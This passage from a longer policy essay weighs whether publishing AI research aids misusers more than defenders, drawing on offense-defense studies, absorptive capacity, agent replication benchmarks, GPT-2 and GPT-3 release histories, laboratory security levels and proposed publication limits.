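When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, critics of the decision borrowed many of their arguments from computer security. Researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the software's maker first, so that the maker can fix it, and tell the public soon afterwards. The critics argued that attackers would build a text generator anyway, and that defenders needed one to study. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that lessons from software flaws apply to AI, and set out what someone would need to know to decide whether they do.

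The danger of a published result depends first on whether attackers would have gained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. If not, it depends on whether they can use the paper, which requires them to notice it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. A working program that exploits a flaw leaves out almost nothing, while other publications are useful only to someone who invests heavily in equipment and further knowledge.

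Defenders also gain only from what they did not already know and can apply, but their gain depends on the available remedies too. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and the fix then reaches most users automatically. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, one building at a time. Defenders against nuclear weapons gain even less, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help them build better bunkers.

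Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are closer to the master key than to the software flaw, because they exploit social habits. Criminals had already used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no update can stop people from identifying each other by voice. The defenders best placed to respond may also be large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers and could have made the discovery without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security, on balance, in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science, so this is not a complete case for secrecy.

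Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, studied when governments should release information that terrorists might use. Officials tended to count the steps requiring expertise that an attacker would still have to take, which Shapiro and Siegel call only half of the question. In one of their examples, two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to analyse a US border check. They found that people on a watch list could exploit the system by presenting poor-quality prints, and that taking prints from more fingers when print quality was poor would improve the check, even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked. The researchers could not have found this fix if the government had kept the data secret. Shapiro and Siegel conclude that release is often the better choice when a government can draw on the rest of society more effectively than terrorists can use the information.

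### Why prior knowledge matters

Economists and management researchers had studied a similar problem in companies, which differ widely in how much they gain from other people's research. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) uses the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. They cite an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP, another language, much more effectively than students who had never programmed.

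Firms acquire much of their absorptive capacity as a by-product of their own research. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can simply buy it by hiring staff or consultants, because new technical staff need time to learn how the firm works, and much of that knowledge is tacit. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may be locked out for good. It no longer recognises which developments matter, so it sees no reason to invest, and catching up becomes more expensive.

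Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that people use much the same prior knowledge to learn from others as to solve new problems. If so, the readers best able to use a paper are often those who could have reached its result without it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expect publication to be most helpful to readers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the result but could not have discovered it.

If a paper doubles every reader's odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing), readers with a middling chance gain the most. A 1% chance rises to about 2% and a 99% chance to 99.5%, while a 50% chance rises to 67%, a gain of 17 percentage points.

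Who benefits from a paper also depends on what the authors release with it. Skilled readers can gain from a new insight but have little need for the code, because they could write it themselves. Code helps less skilled readers, and a trained model's weights help people who can't afford to train one.

### Counting the extra holders

To estimate the effect of a paper on all its readers, sort them into classes and add up

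$$U = \sum_i n_i\,(p_i - q_i)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of readers in class $i$, $p_i$ is the chance that one of them obtains the capability within some period, such as a year, with the paper, and $q_i$ is the chance without it. $U$ is the expected number of extra holders of the capability. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Readers | Chance without the paper | Chance with it | Extra holders | All holders, with the paper |
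|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 strong laboratories | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 small groups, no AI agents | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 1 | 2 |
| The same groups, with agents that can reproduce results but not discover them | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 19 | 20 |
| The same groups, with agents that can sometimes discover the result | 0.001 | 0.002 | 10 | 20 |
| The same groups, with agents that hardly need the paper | 0.0019 | 0.002 | 1 | 20 |

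Without agents, the ten laboratories account for two of the three extra holders and the small groups for one, although each small group's chances double. With agents that can reproduce a paper, the small groups account for 19 extra holders, even though each group still fails 998 times out of 1,000. A very low success rate therefore offers little reassurance when there are many readers.

If agents also improve the chance of success without the paper, the uplift shrinks again. In the last row the paper adds only one holder, as it did before agents existed, but the small groups now include 20 holders instead of two. Low uplift means that withholding this paper would achieve little, even if the world has become more dangerous.

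The formula gives every holder equal weight, which is wrong if the concern is misuse. Suppose one in 1,000 laboratories and one in 100 small groups would misuse the capability. The two extra laboratories then add 0.002 expected misusers, and the 19 extra small groups add 0.19, which is 95 times as many.

When a paper helps laboratories, the more likely harm is that they speed up a competitive race. Over a long enough period, a strong laboratory would probably succeed with or without the paper, so $p$ and $q$ both approach one and the measured uplift approaches zero. But the paper can still save the laboratory time. Rethink Priorities, for example, estimated that GPT-3 brought forward work at DeepMind and Google by six months. An estimate in months can't be added to a count of misusers.

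The choice of $q$ also needs care. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out that analysts can measure marginal risk against the status quo or against another possible release, such as a company's paid service. A developer who compares open weights with complete secrecy will find more uplift than one who compares them with a service whose safeguards users can bypass.

### What do agents gain from a description of the method?

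For AI agents, researchers have measured something close to $p - q$. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used the public contest to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the program behind one record and tried to match the next record. Some agents also received a description of what the next record-holder had changed. The score was the share of the improvement that the agent recovered,

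$$\frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

where each $t$ is a training time. If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent reached nine, it scored 50%.

Without a description, no agent recovered more than 20% of the improvement on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered 40% to 43% when it had pseudocode, a simplified outline of the program. With only a short text written like a paper, it recovered 12% to 25%, depending on how the researchers organised its search. Its best score, 46%, came with the pseudocode, a plain description and the paper-like text together.

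DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with any single description than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. *InnovatorBench* (2025) reports that agents given the known solution also did worse at three kinds of data preparation, where their coding skill limited them, though they did better at designing loss functions and rewards. In the formula, $p$ can fall below $q$ if a reader attempts something too difficult. These models are now old, and agents that write much better code should gain more from the same descriptions.

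Newer work suggests that $q$ is rising too. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave agents the main research questions of three recent conference papers, with the materials for experiments but without the papers or access to the web. In one system, Station, six agents choose their own directions, run experiments and read each other's reports, while a supervising agent discourages them from dropping a direction too soon. Station recovered 62.7% of the papers' main findings on average, compared with 14% to 21% for the other systems tested.

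One of the papers appeared at a 2025 conference, so it may have been in the models' training data. That alone can't explain Station's result, because other systems running on the same models recovered at most 19% of the paper's findings. In a separate test with no target paper, Station's agents studied how one model can pass a preference to another through unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They found that the transfer first strengthened and then weakened as they enlarged the low-rank correction used for fine-tuning. Human researchers reported the same pattern in a paper that came out after the models' training data ended.

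Still, 62.7% is probably too high an estimate of what agents would find if nobody had published anything. Du and Chung's agents already had a good question and suitable materials, and choosing those is part of the discovery. The agents also did worst, at 42%, on the task that required them to train their own networks instead of studying a finished one. Station's score is compatible with the two rejections that Kirgis and colleagues reported, because Du and Chung counted separate findings, while the reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' earlier experiment judged whether each paper was coherent as a whole. Before that experiment, survey respondents had given its agents a median 30% chance of earning at least a weak acceptance.

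So agents raise both chances, and the uplift from a paper depends on which rises faster. Agents may soon have little need for a paper whose result follows from an obvious question and cheap experiments. If the question is surprising, the paper could remain valuable to them for much longer.

### Does tacit know-how make papers safe?

Someone who thinks that most machine learning papers are fairly safe to publish can argue as follows:

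1. A paper leaves out much of the know-how that a reader needs to reproduce a powerful result.
2. Most people who would misuse the result lack that know-how and can't acquire it quickly.
3. People who do have it would mostly reach the result anyway, or have no wish to misuse it.
4. Publishing the paper therefore gives the capability to very few additional misusers.

The record of GPT-3 and DeepSeek-R1 supports the claim that papers leave a lot out. But the argument that these omissions make publication less dangerous fails for results that are easy to use, such as the attack on HAWK, because running a finished program takes little skill. The argument is much more plausible for results that remain hard to carry out, though it faces different kinds of objections.

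Competing laboratories and some governments already have the know-how, and a paper may be all they lack, as DeepMind's quick response to GPT-3 suggests. If a paper helps a laboratory succeed a few months earlier, that can affect the race between developers, even though defenders of publication can fairly say it isn't the misuse people fear from criminals. According to Rethink Priorities, the most important effects of diffusion include changes in who leads, by how much, and how many organisations remain in contention.

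The know-how needed to use a paper becomes easier to get over time, while the paper stays available. Matching GPT-2 took students weeks of guesswork in 2019 and now takes about $40 and a public program. An estimate of a paper's danger should therefore use readers' chances of success over the years in which misuse would matter, which may be much higher than their chances on the day of publication. But over those years, attackers also become more likely to succeed without the paper. If they would have worked out a method in the fourth year and the paper lets them use it in the third, publication gives them the method one year earlier. That may still matter a great deal if defenders needed the year to prepare.

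Papers that each add very little risk can add a lot together. Suppose each of the 10,000 small groups starts with a 0.0001 chance of gaining the capability, and each of 20 papers multiplies that chance by 1.2. The first paper raises the expected number of holders from 1 to 1.2, an increase any reviewer would approve. All 20 papers multiply the chance by 38 and add about 37 expected holders. The twentieth alone adds more than six, though it is no more informative than the first. Bengio and colleagues warn of the same effect with open-weight models, where each release can look acceptable while the total risk grows substantially.

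Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the usual argument that another group would have published the same result anyway, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, if ten groups have the same result and each assumes that the others will publish, each can conclude that its own paper does no harm. Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging a line of research instead of a single paper. For example, one objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was that the model's text was too hard to steer for automated disinformation, but later models accepted instructions such as an article's title. Their advice is sensible, but it makes harm harder to estimate because a reviewer has to predict what other people will build.

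**Sharing.** Most readers can fail without making anyone safe, because one successful group can put its trained weights online. If a fraction $s$ of successful groups would do so, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - s\,p)^n$$

assuming that the groups succeed or fail independently. With 10,000 groups and one successful group in ten willing to share, the chance is about 10% without the paper and 18% with it. With agents that raise $p$ to 0.002, it is 86%. (These numbers are again invented.) After that, the other groups need only enough skill to run the model.

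Researchers who publish a paper can't control whether someone else later releases model weights based on it, and nobody can reverse a release. This weakens the defence that responsibility lies with whoever releases the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that websites can take a model down, which stops many casual misusers, but that determined people can find copies elsewhere. Release is less of a concern for the most expensive models, because the organisations that can afford to train them have commercial reasons to keep the weights. Many developers nevertheless release theirs.

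**Defenders.** If missing know-how keeps a criminal from using a paper, it may also keep a hospital's small computing staff from using it for protection. Publication then helps neither much, and large companies that could apply the paper may already have known its contents. But defenders can ask for help openly, and one skilled defender can protect millions of others if the remedy spreads like a software update. That advantage mostly disappears if each household or office has to change its habits. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* adds that a risk estimate should allow for defences that people build in response, sometimes with the help of the same models.

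The argument that published results are less dangerous because readers lack tacit knowledge is strongest for a single expensive result over a short period. It is much weaker for a whole field's publications over several years, particularly if AI agents can supply the skill that readers lack.

### Four readers

The table gives a rough judgement of how much different readers gain from a paper that comes without weights.

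| Reader | Likely position without the paper | Result that is cheap to use | Result that is expensive to execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory | Often close to the same result | Saves some time | May start a project earlier |
| State | Has money, but may lack experienced staff | Can use it almost immediately | Learns what is worth funding, and still has to assemble a team |
| Start-up | Seldom able to discover it | Gains a great deal | Gains a great deal if someone pays for the computing |
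| Individual | Very unlikely to discover it | Gains most if the paper includes a program, or an agent can write one | Gains almost nothing until someone releases weights |

The early history of large language models fits the last column fairly well. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, the only publicly known builders of similar models were machine learning companies with more than $10 million in capital, or partnerships that included one. Universities, state laboratories and very small companies could all read the GPT-3 paper, but none had publicly built a similar model on their own.

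It is hardest to judge how much a published paper would help a state. Some states may employ people who could produce the research themselves, in which case the paper adds little. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against generalising from such states, because many other potential attackers have far less talent and computing power. A state that is behind can hire people or buy services, but Cohen and Levinthal's work on companies suggests that new hires would need time before their knowledge became useful. How long is unclear, because a government can spend heavily and doesn't have to make a profit.

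Start-ups vary even more. A company founded by engineers from a leading laboratory begins with much of the absorptive capacity that others take years to develop, and may need only money. One founded by capable programmers without that experience is probably among those that a detailed paper would help most, and such a paper could decide whether it succeeds.

AI agents may change the position of individuals most, because they let people rent absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal describe an extreme case in which anyone can take in outside knowledge without special expertise, so a firm's own research does not affect how much it can learn from others. An agent that could reliably turn a paper into a working program would bring individuals close to that case for any result they could test on a cheap machine. If a result required thousands of processors, the agent could write the code, but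 the individual would still have to pay to run it.

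## What should developers publish, delay or hold back?

Publishing usually involves several decisions. A developer can announce what a new model does, describe the method, release the code and settings, share the record of what went wrong, or put the weights online, each at a different time. The numbers in the table are Ben Cottier's estimates for Rethink Priorities.

| What the developer releases | Who gains most | Evidence |
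|---|---|---|
| An announcement | Rivals that already have staff and computing | GPT-3 brought forward work at DeepMind and Google by about six months |
| The method | Anyone who can program it, and above all the owners of large clusters | The Chinchilla rule cuts the computing needed to match GPT-3 about threefold |
| Code, settings and data | Small teams with some experience | EleutherAI saved about a month by copying GPT-3's settings, and lost about four weeks because it lacked public data and code to process it |
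| Failure records | Teams with a large cluster but little practice in using one | No measurements |
| Weights | Anyone able to run the model | Hundreds to thousands of researchers could obtain OPT-175B |

These are rough figures. Cottier's range for the month that EleutherAI saved includes no saving at all.

Cottier also ranks what developers publish by its potential for harm, with algorithmic insights first, followed by training data, trained models, software tools and training code. He is mainly concerned with who builds the most advanced AI and how soon. Someone worried about criminals would probably put trained models first, because using them takes the least skill. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain why a concern like Cottier's puts algorithmic insights above trained models. Stolen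 weights are useful immediately, but they are only one model. A better training method can improve every model its new owner builds, provided that the owner has the computing, data and engineers to apply it.

Cottier's ranking doesn't include failure records. They seem to matter most to a company or state with money but few experienced staff, and very little to a criminal with only a laptop.

### GPT-2 in four stages

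OpenAI described GPT-2's method in February 2019 but released the weights of its four models gradually: the 124-million-parameter model that month, the 355-million model in May, the 774-million model in August and the 1.5-billion model in November. Solaiman and colleagues say the intervals gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits before releasing each larger model.

Releasing a model in stages lets a developer measure how much each increase in size adds, which it can't do if it releases everything at once or nothing. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said the small final increase in credibility made it more inclined to release the full model.

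Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 that wrote propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. A detector that misjudged 5% of human-written posts would wrongly flag 50,000 in every million, while one that misjudged 0.1% would flag 1,000. OpenAI published the detector to help other researchers, while admitting that the release would also help people evade detection.

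After nine months OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. This doesn't show that the staged release prevented any misuse. The model's text may not have been good enough to be worth misusing, and OpenAI expected the risk to rise once such models became more reliable and coherent.

OpenAI called coordination with other developers "difficult, but possible". By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face and the builders of Grover adopted similar staged releases. But the talks required people to discuss unreleased commercial systems, and OpenAI often didn't know whom to contact. The two students at Brown University released their copy later that month, so the other groups' restraint gained very little time.

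A staged release also fails if the weights get out early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI began in 2022 by offering its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Delaying the GPT-3 and Gopher papers

Cottier thinks the four-month delay to the GPT-3 paper and the nine-month delay to the Gopher paper probably slowed diffusion significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

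A delay gains time only until somebody else publishes the same result. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling research behind it, another developer would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months. Holding the papers back for two years might therefore have gained only six months. It could have gained more if the second discoverer had also kept quiet, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year.

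The delay in publishing GPT-3 probably mattered more than the longer delay in publishing Gopher, because GPT-3 convinced other laboratories that large language models were worth building. Those laboratories had already seen GPT-3 by the time DeepMind published Gopher.

OpenAI also published the GPT-3 paper without the blog post that normally accompanied its major results. According to Cottier, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their eventual peak for the first six weeks. They rose sharply in July 2020, when people with early access to OpenAI's service began posting demonstrations on Twitter, including working computer code. So a developer can publish a method without attracting much attention to it, but only until customers start using the product.

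Cottier suspects that OpenAI may have published earlier than it needed to in order to be first. He recommends that developers check whether they are in a race before acting as if they are.

### Why Meta published its logbook

Meta made nearly the opposite choice with OPT-175B in 2022. It gave the weights only to approved researchers, under a non-commercial licence that it said would help prevent misuse, but it published the code and the full logbook for anyone to read. This arrangement makes sense if the main worry is someone using the model to produce spam, but it does nothing to slow another laboratory that wants to train its own model.

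Meta said it released these records in line with guidance from NIST and from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends that researchers report three extra things in a paper: its contribution and motivation, its possible consequences, and the computing it used. It does not recommend publishing a logbook. Meta therefore cited advice on reducing the harm from AI research as a reason for releasing its most practical engineering knowledge, although that advice recommended releasing much less.

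Partnership on AI makes a modest request for computing figures, partly because they help people judge what a malicious group would need to train a similar model. But a rival can use the same figures to plan its budget.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to show how much human work a large run takes when the hardware or the training becomes unstable. They suggest that earlier papers left this out because teams lacked the resources to test each mid-run change separately, and so did not know which ones had helped. They also describe their code as the definitive source for details missing from the paper, including any they overlooked. Code can therefore pass on what Collins called unrecognised knowledge, such as the need for a short lead in the laser.

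Nobody seems to have measured how much the logbook helped later teams. Engineers still recommend it, but its advice on hardware faults quickly became dated. Most of it is useful only to readers with a large cluster, so it offers little to an individual intent on misuse. It could still have saved a well-funded newcomer several weeks of failed launches.

### The case for openness

Meta argued that when only a few rich laboratories have access to large models, only those laboratories can look for harms and design remedies. Zhang and colleagues added that the whole research community should help define what counts as risk or harm. A company that keeps its methods secret keeps more power over how harms are defined, found and remedied, and smaller groups have to spend their limited money rediscovering those methods.

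Publishing lets outsiders check for errors, as happened with DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues found the length bias because DeepSeek had published its formula and other developers had published their code.

Some of this outside research might not need the full model. *Position* (2025) proposes a law requiring leading developers to release small "analog" versions of their models after a fixed delay, and argues that findings from small models usually carry over to large ones. The analogs would help with many studies of behaviour, but would be less useful for problems that appear only at full size, as some did with BLOOM and PaLM.

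Secrecy can also make it harder to hold a company to account. Lawmakers in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois have introduced bills that would require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Hattingh (2025) warns that companies may avoid some of this scrutiny by claiming the information is a trade secret. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a valuable training method or an embarrassing safety record.

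### The case for restraint

Cottier wants to slow the spread of AI methods because he thinks this would delay much more powerful systems and leave fewer developers competing to build them. He makes three proposals, which he thinks are probably worthwhile but need more study.

Under the first, developers would stop posting large new datasets online and instead offer structured access, which lets outsiders train a model on the data without receiving a copy. This would burden small groups most, because they are less able than a company like Google to collect their own text. EleutherAI, for example, lost about a month because it lacked text data.

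He also suggests that researchers privately discuss the risks of publishing important insights with the leading developers. He guesses that respected researchers who prepared good arguments would have a 20% chance of persuading those developers to publish one fewer insight a year as important as the Chinchilla rule. His range is 1% to 50%, so this is little more than an intuition. But such talks would take almost no effort, and they could focus on the few results that would help rivals most.

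Cottier thinks laboratories should spend more on security, though he had not studied the costs in detail. He expects restrictions to work best while training is expensive and developers keep their weights private. If computing becomes cheap enough, how developers handle insights will matter more, but limiting their spread will also be harder. For now he would focus mostly on controlling access to computing.

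Cottier accepts that having fewer leading developers also carries risks. He would combine restraint with closer scrutiny of those developers and support for some research elsewhere, mainly on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

### Why limits on papers are not enough

A laboratory that stops publishing can still leak a method when an engineer changes jobs, a colleague shares code or a rival trains on its model's answers. Some insights are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which an attacker could obtain an algorithmic insight. The 20 experts they consulted thought that even weak attackers could often succeed by exploiting people and careless procedures.

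The report describes five levels of protection, each designed to stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Formal compartments for different projects; monitoring of staff behaviour |
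| 4 | Leading state-backed hackers | Review of publications and social media; limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | The top operations of the most capable states | Isolated facilities, possibly with living quarters; no staff shared between the most secret compartments |

Publication review appears only at level 4, by which point a laboratory would already have restricted who can see the research and how they can copy it. Reviewing every paper would be the wrong priority for a company that let all its engineers read all its code.

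Strict compartments make it harder for researchers to share knowledge, especially tacit knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, which is difficult if they can't talk to one another. The Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov by working beside him, and a laboratory's new staff learn in much the same way, so rules that keep know-how from spies could also keep it from colleagues. The experts mostly agreed that strong security was expensive and necessary against some attackers, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the disruption.

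### Who supports new limits?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says governments and developers may need to restrict the publication of especially dangerous algorithmic secrets. It lists possible precedents, including export controls and the American "born secret" doctrine, which treats certain information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment someone creates it. It leaves the costs and legal barriers as questions for further research.

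*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) opposes controlling research ideas as a main strategy. It accepts that controlling breakthroughs would let governments avoid regulating every user, and that classification might be necessary in a few extremely dangerous areas, but argues that regulating ideas is very difficult, would probably block important benefits and would invite serious abuse. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it seems, because an AI method needs no rare material and is far easier to test than a nuclear weapon.

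American law also limits the government's power to suppress publication. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) reviews cases in which courts treated computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that judges should also consider what the code can do. By that reasoning, a government would presumably find it harder to suppress a paper that explains a method than a program that carries it out.

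The companies have concentrated on theft. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced that they would share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One of their main concerns is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute, welcomed the plan and called for more government oversight.

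In testimony to the US Senate the same month, Toner (2026) argued that preventing distillation should be only one part of protecting American AI research, because companies are also exposed to hacking and to insiders. Toner also warned against assuming that Chinese progress rests only on theft, since Chinese engineers are innovative. Even if American companies stopped every leak, a competitor could work out the same method independently.
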